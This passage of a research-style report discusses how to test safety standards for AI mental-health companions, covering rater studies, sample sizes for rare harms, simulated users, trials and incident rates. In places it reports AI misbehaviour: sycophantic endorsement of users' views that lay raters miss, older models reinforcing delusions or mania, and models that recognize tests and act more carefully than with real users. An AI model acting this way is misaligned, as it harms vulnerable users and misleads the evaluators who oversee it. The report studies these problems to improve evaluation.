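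Patients' results in SUMMIT also hardly depended on who treated them. Differences between providers accounted for about 2% of the variation in depression scores, so no stable quality of a provider, including competence, could have correlated with those scores at more than about 0.14. SUMMIT can't show whether training and supervision had brought everyone up to a good enough level or the differences between providers never mattered much.

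Some evidence supports the "good enough" explanation. *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes from behavioural activation* describes a study by Branson and colleagues, who found no steady relationship between therapists' competence and patients' outcomes, although patients of the most competent 10% of therapists did best and patients of the least competent 10% did worst. If this is typical, a standard will do more good by keeping out the worst performers than by rewarding small differences among the rest. That favors ENACT's approach, which treats a harmful behavior as disqualifying, over ranking by average score.

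AI models are better suited than SUMMIT's providers to testing this link because they vary so much. In Transluce's tests, for example, some older models reinforced delusions or mania far more often than the newest ones. A company could put a dozen of its past models through the same role plays and have independent reviewers rate stored conversations from when each was in use. If the models that did worst in the role plays also did the most harm in real conversations, the company would have good grounds for using the role plays to screen new models. The study would need users' consent and have to account for changes in who used the product, but it would put nobody at additional risk.

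### What users miss

Companies could instead ask users whether a conversation helped. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, show why this isn't enough. GPT-5.6 answered about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post three times: with no particular role, as a close friend and as a licensed therapist. Two other AI models then scored the replies for three kinds of behavior:

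- soothing, such as naming the user's feelings as understandable
- reframing, or offering another way to see the situation
- endorsing, or agreeing with the user about what caused the problem or who was in the wrong

The friend and the therapist both soothed more than the default did. The friend also endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist did the opposite. If a user wrote that her sister had ignored her out of spite, both might comfort her, but the friend would be more likely to agree that the sister acted out of spite.

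The researchers then showed 94 American adults a post and its three replies and asked them to look for these behaviors. Two clinically trained raters had both marked the same 30 instances of endorsement in 60 of the replies. By majority vote, the lay raters noticed 18 of them, or 60%. With so few instances, the true figure could be anywhere from 42 to 75%. The lay raters also rated the friend and the therapist about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 out of 4).

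The missed endorsements weren't necessarily harmful. Someone whose employer cheated him may need to hear that it was unfair. The trained raters agreed only modestly about endorsement, scoring 0.40 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The 30 instances were the ones they agreed on, which were probably among the clearer ones, so lay raters might miss subtle ones even more often. Chi and colleagues didn't measure whether endorsement affected anyone's mood or decisions.

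Even so, a company that relies on user ratings could easily overlook sycophancy, because people may find a reply helpful without noticing that it takes their side. AI judges may be more useful here. In this study, the endorsement scores from each of the two AI judges agreed fairly well with the trained raters' average scores (0.63 and 0.65). But AI judges may miss the same problems as the models they judge, so people with clinical training should still check a sample of their scores.

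### When peer supporters and experts disagree

Trained people also disagree about what good support is. In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?*, 12 trained peer supporters in Singapore each messaged an AI-simulated client for about half an hour. Six mental health professionals, most of them counselors, then reviewed recordings of the conversations.

The peer supporters said they avoided giving advice, but the professionals repeatedly saw them give it before they understood the problem. The professionals were most concerned about possible signs of danger. For example, when a client wrote of wanting to "escape from all these", the peer supporter moved toward solutions without finding out what that meant.

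The researchers treated the professionals' opinions as one perspective, not as the correct answer. The professionals accepted that peer supporters could offer informal reassurance and share a little about themselves, even where a counselor wouldn't. If a company used only clinicians as raters, its chatbot would probably become more clinical, and if it used only peer supporters, it might miss some risks.

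Clinicians should rate AI companions, and so should peer supporters and users, and the results should show where the two groups disagree. On tone, reassurance and the timing of advice, peer supporters' and users' opinions should count as much as clinicians'. When a message may refer to suicide, concern from either group should be enough to send the companion's reply for further review, because checking takes little effort and a missed warning could be fatal.

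### How many tests can rule out a rare harm

If an AI companion gives no harmful replies in 300 independent test conversations, its true rate of harmful replies could still be about 1%.

1. If the true rate is 1%, each conversation has a 99% chance of going well.
2. The chance that all 300 go well is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 5%.
3. By the usual convention, researchers rule out a rate only if it would produce such a clean result less than 5% of the time. They can therefore rule out rates above about 1%, but not lower ones.

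Dividing three by the number of clean tests gives nearly the same answer. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, a company would need about 30,000 clean tests.

| Tests with no harmful reply | Highest rate still plausible | Harmful replies per million conversations at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The figure of 30,000 tests is a minimum. If one harmful reply turns up, the company needs about 47,000 tests in total, with no other harmful replies, to support the same claim. If the judges catch only 60% of harmful replies, as the lay raters did with endorsements, it needs about 50,000 tests in which the judges find none.

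The tests must also be independent. Running the same 100 scripts 300 times each gives 30,000 conversations, but it mostly shows how the model responds to those 100 situations. Transluce ran more than 50,000 conversations, using 157 simulated users to test 77 versions of AI models. That is about 650 conversations per version, so even a version with no failures in testing could have a true failure rate of nearly 0.5%.

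Testing an AI companion with simulated users who are most at risk is more efficient. Suppose that 1% of conversations involve suicidal thoughts, and that the harm in question can occur only in those. If the companion makes no harmful reply in 300 tests with simulated suicidal users, it probably makes one in fewer than 1% of such conversations, or fewer than 1 in 10,000 of all conversations. This estimate holds only if the simulated users resemble real ones, and the tests don't measure harm to other users, such as those with an eating disorder.

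### Simulated users who are too easy to help

Simulated users are the only practical choice for tens of thousands of conversations about suicide, but they can mislead. The simulated client in *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* raised familiar worries about school, friendship and the future, but it wrote long, polished messages and accepted help too readily. In one conversation, it asked the peer supporter how they were doing. "Real people don't speak in paragraphs," one peer supporter said. A professional called the client "too perfect," and another found it implausible that a distressed person would be cheerful within 11 minutes.

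A client like this makes poor helpers look good. Someone who gives advice too early seems to succeed because the client thanks them and feels better, whereas a real person might have stopped replying. The simulation used GPT-4o, and newer models can probably play a more difficult client. But developers shouldn't assume that a simulated user is realistic just because one group thinks so. When the peer supporters and professionals rated the realism of the same conversations, their ratings had a correlation of only 0.18.

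Signs that a user isn't real may also affect the AI companion being tested, because AI models can sometimes recognize a test and may then behave more carefully than they would with a real user. Human helpers do this too. Bergvall and colleagues recorded a therapy session with each patient but told the therapists only that they would assess its "quality," so that the therapists wouldn't tailor the session to the rating scale.

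Testers can make AI role plays harder to recognize by starting them with the opening messages of real conversations, used with permission and stripped of identifying details. They can also measure how much obvious signs of a test change the AI companion's responses. One group of test conversations could include such signs, for example a neat list of symptoms, while another describes the same danger with the typos and half-finished thoughts of a real user. If the AI companion asks about suicide in 90% of the obvious tests and 60% of the others, its score on the obvious tests is a poor guide to its ordinary behavior. Reviewers should then compare the results with a sample of real conversations about similar dangers, because even a realistic simulation may contain signs of a test that people don't notice.

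### What trials have shown about users

A few trials have measured what happens to people who use AI for support. In the best known, Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a generative AI chatbot built to treat mental health problems. They randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder to use the chatbot or join a waiting list. Kabrel (2025), in *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy?*, puts the benefit for depression after eight weeks at about 0.8 standard deviations.

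That is more than twice the average benefit of lay counseling in the pooled trials from low- and middle-income countries (0.32), but the comparison isn't fair. Many of those trials compared lay counselors with some form of care, while the waiting-list group in the Therabot trial got no treatment from the study. Participants also knew whether they had the chatbot, so some of the benefit may have come from their expectations. Kabrel adds that people recruited through social media, as these were, may be more motivated than typical patients, and that most chatbot studies last a few weeks and cover only mild to moderate problems.

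Staff also monitored the Therabot participants' conversations and could step in if a participant seemed to be in danger or the chatbot gave a bad reply. This was the right way to run the trial, but it means the results are for a chatbot under human supervision. A company that offered the same chatbot without monitors couldn't count on the same results.

The trial was also far too small to establish safety. About 100 people used the chatbot during the main comparison, so even if it had not seriously harmed any of them, the true rate of serious harm could have been as high as 3%.

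Chi and colleagues cite an earlier trial of Woebot, which found that symptoms of depression fell over two weeks. Woebot followed a fixed treatment program, so that result is weak evidence about an assistant that can discuss anything. Neither trial tested a safety standard, because everyone who used the chatbot in each trial had the same safeguards.

### Randomizing one safeguard

The clearest way to test a standard is to change one safeguard and keep everything else the same. For example, a company could test whether an AI companion should ask directly about suicidal thoughts and plans. When its software detected possible danger, all users would get the usual crisis-line message, and a randomly chosen half of them would also get the direct questions.

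The main outcome could be whether the user reached a crisis line, a clinician or a trusted person within a day. Researchers would ask users about their distress a week later and check whether they had stopped confiding in the AI companion. They would have to count everyone assigned to each group, including people who left when they saw the questions. Otherwise, a safeguard that drove away the most suicidal users would appear to have made the rest safer.

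A trial with about 1,400 people would probably detect the difference if the questions raised the share of users who reached someone from 10% to 15%. Serious harm is much rarer, so researchers would need about 470,000 people to show that a safeguard cut it from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. No lay counseling program could run a trial of that size, but OpenAI might have enough users, since its estimate of suicidal planning or intent among ChatGPT users came to about 1.2 million people a week. Finding out what happened to them would be harder, because the company sees only what they do in its product and many won't answer a survey.

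This trial would be easier to justify than one that took supervision away from lay counselors, because nobody would lose an existing protection. It would still need users' consent and an independent board that could stop it. A company that had already decided to add a safeguard could learn a lot just by choosing at random which users got it first.

Supervision is harder to test this way, because a correction to a model normally reaches all its users. Researchers could instead randomize versions of a product. Outside reviewers would examine conversations from both versions, but the company would use their findings to correct only one version until the trial ended. Any dangerous fault would have to be fixed in both, so the trial could test only the value of correcting less serious ones.

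### Comparing an AI companion with trained lay helpers

Kabrel recommends noninferiority trials that compare chatbots directly with human therapists. For most AI companions, a trained and supervised lay counselor would be a more suitable comparison. A trial could recruit people waiting for counseling at ordinary clinics and randomly assign them to three groups:

- a lay counselor with regular supervision
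- an AI companion that meets the proposed standard, with the human backup it would have in ordinary use
- a chatbot that makes friendly conversation but uses no counseling techniques

Kabrel suggests the last kind of chatbot as a control for people's expectations. It would still need the same crisis procedures as the AI companion. If both chatbots helped equally, the benefit would probably come from having something to talk to, and the counseling skills in the standard would have added little.

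A noninferiority margin of 0.16 standard deviations would preserve half of lay counseling's average advantage. With that margin, the trial would need about 480 people in each group. It should follow them for at least six months to see whether any benefit lasted. The human backup during the trial should be no better than what the company plans to provide afterward. If researchers read every message during the trial, the company would have to continue that monitoring or run another trial without it.

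Noninferiority on symptoms wouldn't show that the AI companion was as safe as the counselor. If none of the 480 people who used it came to serious harm, the true rate could still be about 0.6%. The trial would also miss people who never seek counseling, who may depend most on AI.

### Counting incidents against a known denominator

Once millions of people use a product, incident reports can reveal harms that trials were too small to detect. To interpret these reports, researchers need to know how many users or conversations the harm could have affected.

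Companies' reports of harm should be compared by rate, not by number of cases. Suppose one company reports 40 cases in which its AI companion encouraged self-harm, out of 20 million conversations with distressed users, and another reports ten cases out of one million. The second company has fewer cases, but its rate is five times as high, at ten per million compared with two. The comparison is fair only if both companies define distress and encouragement in the same way.

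They would also have to be equally good at finding cases. Many users won't report a harmful reply, and some won't recognize one, so independent reviewers should also check a random sample of conversations. If users report two cases per million conversations and reviewers find three in a sample of 100,000, users are probably reporting about one case in 15. With only three cases, though, the true rate could be from 6 to 88 per million, so comparing two good products would take a much larger sample.

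Incident rates could also help test standards that can't be randomized. If companies adopted a standard at different times, researchers could check whether harm fell at each company after adoption while staying level at those that hadn't yet adopted it. Reports might rise at first simply because companies were looking harder. To avoid mistaking this for an increase in harm, the same reviewers should rate conversations from before and after the change, using the same definitions and without knowing which are which.
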